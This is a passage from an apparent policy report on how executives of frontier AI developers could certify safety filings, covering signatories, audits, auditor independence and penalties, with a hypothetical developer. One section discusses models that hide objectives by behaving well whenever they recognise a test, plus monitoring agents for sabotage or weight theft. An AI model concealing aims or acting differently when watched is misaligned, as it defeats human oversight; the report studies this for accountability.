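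If the head of safeguards signs alone, the filing will probably be accurate, but nobody who controls the budget will be accountable for it. A chief executive who signs alone can certify only what his staff choose to tell him. SB 1047 would have required the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A technical head understands the tests and directs many engineers, but she is usually also responsible for finishing the next model and may not want to report that its safeguards are late. The head of security knows who can access the model weights but may know nothing about the filter.

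Aviation rules choose the signer by authority. Under eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), an airline must identify an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff they need. The executive signs the safety policy, which must include a clear statement about providing the necessary resources, and must act when safety performance is substandard. The executive must also appoint managers who look for hazards and report regularly, so the person who signs also has a source of information about safety.

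Since 2024 these rules have also covered companies that both design and build an aircraft, such as Boeing, which now need an accountable executive. These companies had to submit a plan for the regulator's approval by 28 November 2024 and must have the whole safety system working by 28 May 2027. This is a real example of a dated safety plan with a named executive. Blazer and Coglianese had complained in 2019 that Boeing's chief executive had no personal duty to certify the safety of its planes. The accountable executive signs a policy but still does not certify that any aircraft is safe.

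The aviation test is useful for AI laboratories owned by larger companies, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind. The laboratory's chief may know the models well but depend on the parent company for computing power and staff. A rule based on who controls those resources might require someone at the parent to sign.

Companies can also avoid a rule by changing job titles. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new duties after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. The resulting *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) addresses job titles in its definitions. Mark Zuckerberg must certify for as long as he is chief executive or president. After him, whoever does the job must certify, "regardless of title", and if two people share it, both must.

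New York used to let companies choose which senior officer certified. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *Cybersecurity*, it could be the head of information security, the chief financial officer or another executive. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) instead requires two signatures, from the highest-ranking executive, who has the most authority, and the chief information security officer, who should know the most.

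When two people sign, each can assume that the other has checked. The Facebook order reduces this risk by giving the chief executive and the compliance officers separate lists of material to rely on, and the FTC (2019) stressed that they must certify independently. The same arrangement would suit a frontier developer. The chief executive and the head of safeguards would sign separate statements about the same filing. The head of security and other managers would give them sub-certifications.

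The UK's Senior Managers regime, which began in 2016 after the financial crisis, covers more people. Each senior manager at a bank or insurer has a statement of her responsibilities, and regulators can act against her if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. An AI developer could similarly make one manager responsible for the security of the model weights, another for misuse filters and a third for models that only its staff use. If the weights were stolen, it would then be clear who had been responsible for protecting them.

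UK financial regulators must also approve senior managers before they start. The Financial Conduct Authority decided 94.7 percent of applications within two months (FCA, 2026). Two months is a long time for a developer to be without a head of safeguards. The UK government now plans to let regulators accept a notice of appointment instead for some roles (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026), and a notice would probably be enough for AI developers.

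### What an executive can honestly certify

The easiest thing to certify is that a filing is accurate. California is about to require this of companies that handle personal data in ways that put people's privacy at risk. By 1 April 2028 they must send the state a summary of the risk assessments they did in 2026 and 2027, and then another every year. The California Privacy Protection Agency originally proposed that an executive certify that she had "reviewed, understood, and approved" every assessment, but later narrowed the certification, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the final rule, she attests only that the company did the assessments and that the information in the filing is "true and correct" (quoted in myctrl.tools' *7157(b)(5)*).

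The summary consists mostly of the number of assessments and the kinds of data they covered, so a diligent executive could check it in an afternoon. But the agency can't tell from an accurate filing whether the assessments were any good, though it can demand the full reports, which are then due within 30 days. An AI rule should copy the narrow wording but have executives certify more informative facts.

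Internal controls are better to certify, provided that the certification separates having a control from using it. "We require two people to approve access to the weights" can be true even if nobody follows the procedure. An executive can confirm "Our auditors checked 60 requests from this quarter and found both approvals for 57" by reading the audit. That statement is also more useful than "the control is effective", a judgment that depends on whether three missing approvals in 60 are tolerable.

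Certifying a milestone is simple if the plan set the test in advance. Larkfield's head of safeguards can certify that the outside laboratory ran the agreed test on the version customers use, and that the filter blocked 1,912 of 2,000 harmful prompts and 31 of 2,000 ordinary questions.

An honest executive could hardly ever certify that a model is safe, though many people would prefer that certification. Suppose Larkfield sends its filter 3,000 dangerous requests and the filter blocks every one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would let through about 40 of 40,000 such requests in a year. The calculation also assumes that attackers write the same sort of requests as testers and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Larkfield can't promise either. Nobody has settled how much remaining risk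 counts as safe.

An executive who must certify that an AI system is "safe" will have her lawyers define the word so that the statement is true, probably as "passed the company's own tests". It would be more honest to have her certify that the system passed those tests.

The signing executive can still answer for her judgement in a limited way, by certifying that the attached risk assessment is the one she had when she approved the release and that she knows of no contradicting evidence except what the filing lists. If she had seen an assessment that found greater risk and left it out, the certification would be false even if the model never harmed anyone.

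### A model certification

Larkfield's two officers could each sign the following statement every quarter:

1. I have read this filing and the test results in Annex A.
2. I asked the person responsible for each milestone and control whether its entry is correct and complete, and I followed up every answer that was unclear or conflicted with something else I knew. Annex B lists whom I asked, on what date, and which records I saw.
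3. Having done this, I believe that the facts in this filing are true and that it omits nothing that would make them misleading.
4. The filing marks each milestone due this quarter as met or missed, using the test in the plan.
5. Each control in Annex A operated throughout the quarter, except on the dates shown there. Someone who does not run the control tested it, and the annex gives the results, including failures.
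6. I know of no test result, incident or written objection from staff that contradicts this filing, apart from those in Annex C.
7. (Chief executive only) I control the money, staff and computing power that the plan needs. Annex D lists every request for them from the head of safeguards that I refused or reduced.

The text requires no prediction or opinion about whether a model is safe. Its seventh paragraph borrows from aviation. In the June example, the chief executive would have had to report that he refused 12 engineers, five months before the filter failed. If he had a good reason, he could give it in the annex.

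The sixth paragraph adapts the Facebook order, under which the signatories certify that the company is "not aware" of any material non-compliance that it has not corrected or disclosed. On its own, this wording gives companies a reason not to look for problems, so it works better after the second paragraph, which requires the officer to ask about them. The Facebook order also requires the company to keep for five years any documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance, and an AI rule should do the same.

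Officers also need a statement they can truthfully sign when the company has missed some requirements. Before 2023, a New York financial company could not certify compliance if it had found any failure, however minor or quickly repaired, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*. If a company has 200 requirements and a 99 percent chance of meeting each one in a given year, and failures are independent, it will meet all 200 in only about 13 percent of years. A rule that strict pressures executives to overlook small failures.

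New York now lets companies choose between two documents, both due by 15 April and signed by the same two officers. In one, the company certifies that it "materially complied" during the previous year. In the other, it acknowledges that it did not, identifies every section it failed to meet, describes how badly it failed, and either gives a timetable for repair or confirms that the repair is complete. Executives can therefore report noncompliance on time without certifying anything false.

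The New York rule has two weaknesses that an AI rule could avoid. It does not define material compliance, so a company can still persuade itself that it complies and certify. It also does not automatically protect a company that files an acknowledgment. The regulator must consider good faith, cooperation and whether a violation was deliberate when it sets a penalty, but a nervous executive may see the acknowledgment mainly as a confession. Larkfield's officers would have less discretion, because their fourth paragraph makes them report each milestone separately.

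### An executive who never asked

In October 2027 a software update switches off an earlier version of Larkfield's filter for 13 days. The quarterly filing lists the filter among the controls that operated without interruption, and the chief executive signs. Whether he is personally liable depends on the knowledge standard:

| What the chief executive did | Actual knowledge | Reasonable inquiry | Strict responsibility |
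|---|---|---|---|
| Read the incident report and signed anyway | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Never asked about the filter | Not liable, unless he deliberately avoided finding out | Liable | Liable |
| Asked, heard that it was "mostly fine" and left it there | Probably not liable | Probably liable | Liable |
| Asked and checked the log, which an engineer had falsified | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

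An actual-knowledge standard is the fairest to the executive in the last row but much too lenient for the one in the second. *Certification of Compliance*, an old form from the New York State Department of Financial Services, came close to this standard. The board or a senior officer certified that the company's programme complied "to the best of" their knowledge, having reviewed documents "as necessary". An officer who believed that no review was necessary could therefore sign honestly without reading any documents.

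The 2023 amendment dropped those phrases. A certification must now rest on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance, and the company must keep them for five years. An executive who certifies compliance without asking about it has a problem under this wording even if the company complied, because his certification has no basis.

Another way to hold the signatory accountable is to make them describe their own conduct. In the California Code of Regulations' *Certification of Records*, a form from the state's waste rules, the signatory declares, "I have inquired of the person or persons who manage the system". A signatory who is honestly mistaken about the records still knows whether they asked. The executive who submits the privacy filings similarly attests to meeting the agency's conditions for doing so, one of which is knowing enough about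 the assessments to give accurate information.

This matters where the legislature will punish only deliberate falsehoods. If the certification includes a statement that the executive asked, an executive who never asked has knowingly signed something false. Larkfield's second paragraph includes such a statement, and the annex of names and dates would make the lie fairly easy to prove.

How much an executive must ask before signing is harder to define. The Facebook order uses a closed list. Zuckerberg must rely solely on his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from the staff who run the privacy programme, summaries of the quarterly privacy reviews (and, for the yearly certification, the written programme itself) and any material issues in incident reports. The list protects an honest executive from the charge that he should have looked elsewhere, but nearly everything on it comes from the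 people whose work he is certifying. An AI rule should add the reports of outside testers and any written objections from other staff.

Under strict responsibility, an executive cannot use ignorance as a defense, and the regulator does not have to prove what he knew or should have asked. The executive also has a strong reason to build controls that catch falsified logs. But he is liable even if he has taken every precaution anyone could suggest, so he gains less from taking them. None of the five precedents clearly holds individuals to this standard.

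A reasonable compromise would make the company responsible for any materially false filing, whoever was at fault. An officer would face civil liability if she had not made a reasonable inquiry, and criminal liability only if she knew the filing was false. The executive in the second row would then be liable and the one in the last row would not, while the company would be responsible for its engineer in both cases.

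### Where the signature goes

Having people sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom does not appear to make their answers more honest. A 2012 paper reported that it did for tax and insurance forms, and its five authors later joined two other researchers to test the idea again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no effect in five related experiments. It also found none when the team repeated one of the original experiments with a large sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

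The 2012 paper also included a study of 13,488 car-insurance customers who reported their mileage. The bloggers at Data Colada, which re-examines published research, concluded that the study contained fabricated data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. Their later post, *Clusterfake*, raised concerns about another of the paper's experiments.

The evidence is a little better on whether signing anything at all makes people more honest. In *Collective Honesty?*, a small laboratory study, 2 of 20 people exaggerated their results after signing at the top of a form, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven larger studies, found that written promises to be honest may help, but only slightly. Unlike the ordinary people in these experiments, executives have lawyers and much more to lose, so the legal consequences and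 the questions they have to ask probably matter more to them than the act of signing. California's privacy agency has dropped the signature and relies on a declaration under penalty of perjury, with the executive's name and title.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and recruitment

Safety staff could reasonably fear that a certification rule would make them scapegoats. A chief executive could deny the safeguards team resources, let its head certify the missed milestone and then replace her. Requiring both of them to sign helps, and so does the annex of refused requests. The Facebook order goes further by protecting the compliance officer's job. The company can remove the officer only if a majority of a committee of independent directors agrees. Only another independent committee can recommend that committee's members, which makes it harder for a dominant chief executive to fill it with friends.

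A board can still make someone's job unbearable without dismissing her, so she also needs a way to report problems privately. Aviation companies must let employees report hazards confidentially and without fear of reprisal, and large manufacturers must send the regulator a summary of these reports every six months.

Sub-certification can shift blame further down the company. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Now It's Personal* suggests that companies consider collecting statements from managers to support the California attestation. That is sensible, but a junior engineer should not become the main defendant for certifying one log. The rule could limit personal liability for honest mistakes to the two senior officers, while still holding anyone who falsifies a record liable.

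The complaint about defensive paperwork is the best supported, mostly by evidence from the UK. The UK's Certification Regime requires financial companies to certify every year that certain employees below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. In the 58 responses to HM Treasury's consultation on reform, large companies described thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents said that the certificate had become a formality. Many of the respondents were companies that would save money under a lighter regime, but the government also concluded that several of the statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct.

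The UK government and its regulators want to halve the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime while keeping senior managers individually accountable. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). The law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) notes that taking the yearly certificates out of statute needs an Act of Parliament. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) reports that the King's Speech in May included a bill to halve the burden.

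The UK is therefore cutting back routine certificates for large numbers of staff, while keeping named people at the top responsible. Some respondents also warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps or overburden the people who remain. This supports giving an AI rule a small number of signatories and a short list of facts to certify. If Larkfield's filing covers 20 milestones and 10 controls, the chief executive can spend ten minutes on each in five hours a quarter, but if it covers 2,000 controls he will sign without reading it.

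Personal liability might also deter capable people from taking the job. Kelley Kronenberg's *Executives to Face Perjury Charges for Company Data Practices*, a law firm's post about the California filings, argues that executives will have to certify technical assessments they cannot verify. It says they could lose their positions if they refuse to sign and risk prosecution if they sign, and that liability insurance may not cover them. The firm, which sells advice on the subject, overstates the danger, because an honest executive who relies on a wrong report has not committed perjury.

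The worry that certification will deter good candidates is more convincing for the head of safeguards than for the chief executive. Few people have the right experience, and they could do research elsewhere without signing anything. A rule that punished them for a model's unexpected behaviour would probably drive some of them away. But a duty to ask careful questions and report the answers is close to what a good head of safeguards already does, and the right to take refused requests to a regulator might attract some candidates.

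A signer who joins Larkfield in November can't truthfully certify that a control worked in October. She should be able to certify only the period from her first day and attach her predecessor's signed statement for the earlier weeks. If the predecessor refuses, Larkfield should disclose the refusal in the filing.

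## Checking a filing with records, auditors and tests

An outsider with access to a developer's records and staff can check most of the facts in a certified filing within a few months. Even with full access, nobody can yet prove that a model is safe or that it has no hidden aims. Most of the checking under a certification rule should therefore focus on safeguards and controls. Some outside checking is essential, because executives are more likely to claim that bad controls work when no auditor examines those controls.

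### Five ways to catch a false statement

Suppose Larkfield's filing for the last quarter of 2027 contains five false statements. An auditor would need a different method to catch each one, and the methods lower in the table generally cost more.

| Method | False statement it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing | "We met the filter milestone", when the annex gives results for a model that Larkfield no longer sells | Any falsehood that Larkfield repeats consistently |
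| Inspect records made at the time | "The filter ran all quarter", when it was off for 13 days in October | Falsified logs, and anything that nobody recorded |
| Interview staff | "Two people review every request for access to the weights", when one of them approves requests without reading them | Whatever staff do not know or will not tell |
| Repeat the tests | "The filter blocks 95 percent of harmful prompts", when it blocks 88 percent of new ones | Dangers outside the test, and later changes to the filter |
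| Stay inside the company | "Every model above the computing limit has the filter", when 300 engineers use one without it | Concealment by people who control what the auditor sees |

Reading works well only if the plan fixed its tests in advance, so that the auditor can compare the filing with the plan. General documents are much less useful. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that organisation charts and board minutes are easy to hand over but reveal little about what staff do. In the cheapest review they describe, an accounting firm relies on such sources, and the developer then announces that a review took place. A rule should not accept this as an audit, because a company could buy such a review without anyone looking at a log.

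Records usually provide the most useful evidence for the effort, because people and software create them before anyone knows which facts will be embarrassing. The auditor should take them directly from the company's systems instead of accepting a copy prepared by the safeguards team. She should also search the whole log if a computer can do it. If she checked only five random days out of the quarter's 92, she would have just a 54 percent chance of picking a day during the October outage.

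Sampling makes more sense for records that a person has to read. If 3 percent of access requests lack approval, a sample of 60 has an 84 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent lack approval, the chance falls to 45 percent.

Auditors can use interviews to check whether staff take a recorded procedure seriously. An auditor could ask the second approver to explain the last request she approved, or watch her handle the next one. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not told senior managers. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or own shares that will rise if the next model comes out on time. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

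The auditor needs new prompts for a repeat test, because Larkfield could have trained its filter on the old ones, but 300 can be enough instead of 2,000. A filter that blocks 88 percent of harmful prompts has less than one chance in 1,000 of blocking at least 285 of the 300, or 95 percent. However, a filter that blocks 95.6 percent, the rate Larkfield reported, would fall short of 285 about a quarter of the time. A narrow failure in a short retest should therefore lead to a full test before any penalty.

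An auditor who stays inside the company can also see what happens between tests, for example if staff tighten the filter for the test and relax it a month later. The AI evaluator METR now has similar access at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. However, an auditor who has worked beside the safeguards team for two years may find it hard to criticise them.

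Outsiders can also leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This risk justifies making auditors read sensitive documents on site, but not withholding the documents from them. The auditor should report any refusal of access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the auditor draw unfavourable conclusions from a refusal without good reason.

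### How much confidence an audit gives

"Outside auditors found no problems" can describe three weeks of testing or three years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to distinguish them:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they would catch | What they would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system, typically for a few weeks, and largely accept what the company tells them | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
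| 2. Moderate | Spend months interviewing staff, reading records of decisions and repeating some of the company's tests | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
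| 4. Very high | Verify the hardware and logs, and inspect sites without warning | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls these cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 its authors thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that could do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for it, but the paper is fairly candid about what each level would miss.

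A certification rule needs at least level 2. At level 1 the auditor mostly trusts the company statements she is supposed to be checking. Level 2 would probably miss a determined fraud, but the securities studies suggest that carelessness and optimism cause more errors than fraud does. Even a cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05 percent of Larkfield's $10 billion revenue.

An audit can also give a wrong picture of a company even if every finding is accurate. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The auditors may test the best-known product while a special version for one customer has weaker safeguards. Engineers may change a setting the week after the audit. Even if the model's filter works perfectly, thieves may copy the weights and run the model without the filter.

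Larkfield's filing should therefore list every model version in use, including those available only to its staff, and the auditor should choose which to examine. The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, so Larkfield could not keep citing a December result for a filter it replaced in January.

### Following the plan, and having a good one

An auditor can check whether the company did what it promised or whether the promise was good enough. Homewood and colleagues call these compliance and adequacy reviews. Suppose Larkfield had promised only that its filter would block half of all harmful prompts, and it blocks 52 percent. Larkfield would pass a compliance review, but an adequacy reviewer should reject the plan.

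The yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315 is a compliance audit. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's guide, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material departures and the company's internal controls. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is similar, but its independent verification organizations (IVOs) would assess adequacy.

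The text that the House of Representatives received sets a fast timetable for these assessments. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less opportunity to negotiate softer wording before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report within seven days.

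The bill is weaker on how IVOs would be licensed. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find that every element of the proposal is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No known method can ensure that, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret "ensure" loosely or license nobody. If she licensed nobody, the largest developers would never need an assessment, because that duty begins only once there is a licensed IVO with spare capacity.

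An IVO can also lose its licence over a problem it failed to identify, so it has a reason to list every weakness it can think of, which could make the important ones hard to find. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but this much makes losing the licence the main penalty for carelessness.

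A certified dated plan needs both an adequacy review and a compliance audit. The adequacy reviewer should examine the plan before it takes effect, while Larkfield can still change a milestone that is too easy, and again whenever the company wants to alter the plan. The compliance auditor should examine the results as each milestone falls due. Keeping the two reviews separate also protects the signing executive, who certifies that Larkfield met its milestones and should not be liable if a reviewer later decides they were too easy.

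### Why accounts are easier to audit

A financial auditor has advantages that an AI auditor lacks. Accountants follow agreed rules for measuring revenue, and a bank can confirm how much money a company has. If a company counts a sale that never happened, the cash never arrives, and the company may have to publish corrected accounts. Researchers used these corrections to find out how many companies had hidden weak controls.

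Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has written generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Developers may write some themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that it could resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Developers have much of the expertise, but they would be setting the standard for their own audits. Audit methods also have to keep changing, because *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

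Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each vague commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Their example is keeping a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. A company could appoint two people to monitor it, review the threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then test a random sample of the controls. This makes an AI audit much more like a financial one, but the safety case could still be wrong even if every control were in place.

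A harder problem is that AI safeguards have no equivalent of corrected accounts. A bad safeguard may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt, and a long period without harm is weak evidence that safeguards work. If ten developers had such poor safeguards that each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of five years without one.

A regulator could create a partial substitute by having Larkfield keep a copy of every model and filter it certified, and having an outside laboratory attack them again a year later. If the laboratory found a flaw that the original test should have caught, Larkfield would publish a correction. If only a newly invented attack worked, the original certification would stand, but the retest would show how quickly test results go out of date. Incidents can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's disclosure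 about its unfiltered contractor chats, for example, revealed a past failure without a disaster.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that ordinary testing cannot confirm some of the things governments most want to know, such as whether a model has hidden objectives. Testers can observe only what a model does, and a model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one.

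More tests help to detect a model's hidden aim only if the model sometimes reveals it. If a model did so in one test out of 1,000, it would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests undetected. But if it recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, even three million clean results would not show whether it had a hidden aim. The argument is therefore strongest for models that can tell when they are being tested, and models have become better at this.

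The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for checking claims about a model's bias or robustness, or for showing that it *has* a certain ability. Tests can also measure how often Larkfield's filter blocks a given set of prompts. The paper also reads some laws rather strictly. It ranks SB 53 among the hardest to verify, but much of that law requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, which an auditor can check.

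Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to let outsiders look inside the models. One method uses *linear probes*, simple statistical tools that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use, in which case most alarms would be false. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would produce about 97 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question on their own, and add that outside evaluators seldom have the access they would need.

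The best reply for someone drafting a certification is to leave out claims that nobody can measure, and have executives certify controls and records instead. Larkfield's chief executive can't know whether a model has hidden aims, but he can certify facts that would limit the damage if it did:

- no model could change its own weights or switch off its monitoring during the quarter without approval from two people;
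- software recorded every action that Larkfield's AI agents took on its systems, and a separate program searched all the records for signs of sabotage or theft;
- the search raised 412 alarms, of which staff have resolved 403 and are still investigating nine.

An auditor can check these statements by reading the records and running a few trials. For example, she could have an agent try to copy a dummy file labelled as model weights, to see whether the alarm goes off.

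The companies in the White House accord have promised internal controls that will monitor the "alignment" of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor can check access by comparing the systems a model entered with a list of those it had permission to enter. It is much harder to check whether the model is aligned, and an executive should not have to certify that it is.

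Certifying controls gives less assurance than certifying safety, because every control could work while a model did something that nobody had thought to monitor. The filing should state that it doesn't cover the model's aims, since customers might otherwise take a clean audit as proof that the model is safe.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both forbid developers to make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and both bar other financial ties between auditor and developer. But the developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it next time. Brundage and colleagues think such payment rules are not enough, and want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

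With so few frontier developers, evaluators can hardly avoid depending on individual clients. In other fields, according to the paper, a client typically threatens a firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's yearly fees. An evaluator with six equally large clients, such as the six companies in the White House accord, would get 17 percent of its fees from each.

Under an agreement with Anthropic, evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also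 helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in whether they trust the models. These interests don't mean that its evaluators will be lenient, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they are.

A rule could avoid much of the problem by having developers pay a levy to the regulator, which would assign auditors for fixed terms of perhaps three years. Larkfield could object to an auditor who owned shares in a competitor, but not to one with a reputation for being difficult. The rule would also bar the auditor from selling Larkfield any other services.

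Auditors also need oversight. US financial auditors have had their own regulator since 2002, and its inspectors have still found auditors giving opinions on controls without enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also report that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, both require that signature. Under the federal bill, an auditor would personally certify her findings about a developer's framework, but no executive would have to sign the framework itself.

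### Finding enough auditors

No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rated six types in 2025. The four biggest accounting firms scored high for reviewing compliance and handling secrets but low for knowledge of AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had deep knowledge of frontier models but no experience of compliance reviews, though METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The obvious solution is a joint team, in which an accounting firm traces approvals and an evaluator tests the filter. One of them should be responsible for the whole audit.

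Frontier developers want to hire the same people who know enough to audit them. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California agency that receives developers' risk summaries. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because excluding everyone with shares might leave too few people.

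An evaluator's affiliations, as well as money, could bias its work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a good deal of AI safety research. These ties might make an evaluator too ready to find danger, or too friendly with a developer whose staff share its outlook. Publishing the tests and reasoning would help with both problems, because people with other views could then repeat the work.

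The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, which will soon increase demand for auditors. They have also agreed to announce a roadmap and timeline for their technical safety controls by the same day. By 6 December the companies had apparently not said whom they would appoint. Anthropic has disclosed the most. When it announced METR's access in October, it cited its pledge under the accord and also named Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as evaluators. It has not said whether any of the three will be its auditor under the accord.

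The roadmaps could give the new auditors some dated promises to check. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet the deadline for hiring them by signing a contract on 31 December and still have no audit findings a year later.

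## Enforcing deadlines and punishing false certifications

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could break a certification rule by filing late, missing a milestone, weakening its plan just before a deadline or signing something false. These violations need different responses, or executives will have little reason to admit a missed milestone.

| Event | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
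| Late filing | The report due on 15 January arrives on 27 January | A small daily charge |
| Missed milestone, honestly reported | The filter blocks 1,840 of 2,000 harmful prompts instead of 1,900, and Larkfield tells the regulator within 10 business days | A new date, monthly reports and no larger release until the filter passes; a fine if Larkfield keeps missing |
| Weakened plan | In October, Larkfield cuts the pass mark from 1,900 to 1,700 | The old pass mark stays in force unless the regulator agrees to the change |
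| False certification | The officers certify 1,912 when the laboratory reported 1,840 | A heavy fine for Larkfield, and personal penalties that depend on what each officer knew or should have asked |

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, makes only some of these distinctions. Under the text the House of Representatives received, a large developer would pay $10,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement, which lists its owners and contacts. Other breaches of the bill's transparency section carry a maximum of $1 million a day, whether a developer forgets to list the languages its model supports or conceals the theft of its model weights. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so a missed milestone would carry the same maximum whether the developer reported it or hid it. A court could impose less, but the bill doesn't direct it to impose a smaller penalty on a developer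 that came forward.

### Who may change a deadline

Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days of the change. The developer can therefore make the change before justifying it publicly. Illinois has a similar rule, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

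That is reasonable for a document that describes procedures, because a developer that discovers a new kind of attack should be able to change its methods the same day. It doesn't work for deadlines. Suppose Larkfield realises on 20 November that its filter will fail the test due on 1 December, and moves the date to 1 June. Nothing is then due on 1 December, so Larkfield hasn't missed a deadline. It only has to publish its reasons by 20 December, and anyone who relied on the original date might not learn them until nearly three weeks after it had passed.

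Anthropic's voluntary roadmap shows both good and bad practice. The company announced one change of date ten days ahead and gave a reason, but retired another goal 18 days after its deadline. A binding rule could work as follows:

- Larkfield may strengthen a milestone or bring it forward at any time, and tells the regulator the same day.
- To postpone or weaken a milestone, the two certifying officers apply at least 60 days before the deadline. They state what has changed since Larkfield filed the plan, what work it has done and how it will limit the risk in the meantime.
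- The regulator publishes the application, without any dangerous details, and answers within 30 days. Until it agrees, the old terms apply.
- Larkfield may apply later than that only because of something it could not reasonably have foreseen.

If the regulator doesn't respond in time to a request for a new date, the old date should stand, because otherwise an understaffed agency would approve requests by default. But Larkfield should not pay fines for the days it spent waiting for an overdue answer.

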